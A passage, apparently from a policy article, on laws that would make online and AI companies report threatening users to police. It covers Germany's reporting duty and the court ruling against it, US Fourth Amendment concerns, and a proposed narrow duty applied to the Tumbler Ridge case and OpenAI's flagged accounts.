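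Critics of such laws worry most that companies will report almost everyone, because they can be fined for missing a real threat but not for reporting a harmless person. Germany required large social networks to send death threats and some other illegal posts to its federal police from February 2022, with details that could identify the author. The police expected about 250,000 reports a year. Google and Meta sued, and a Cologne court ruled within weeks that Germany could not impose the duty on them, because EU law left their supervision to Ireland, where they have their European headquarters.

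In the United States, a duty that also included searching for threats could make the evidence unusable in court. The Fourth Amendment restricts government searches, and a company that searches users' messages on the government's orders can count as the government's agent. A court could then exclude the messages from a trial, and a dangerous person might go free. Congress avoided this problem in the law on child abuse material, which requires companies to report what they find but not to look for it.

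Lior favours a similarly narrow duty, limited to conversations that automated systems have already flagged. Lior considers Tumbler Ridge a relatively simple case because people had also reviewed the flagged conversations. Such a law would have covered Van Rootselaar's first account, but it might not have covered her second unless the software had flagged that too or the law also required OpenAI to look for people it had banned.
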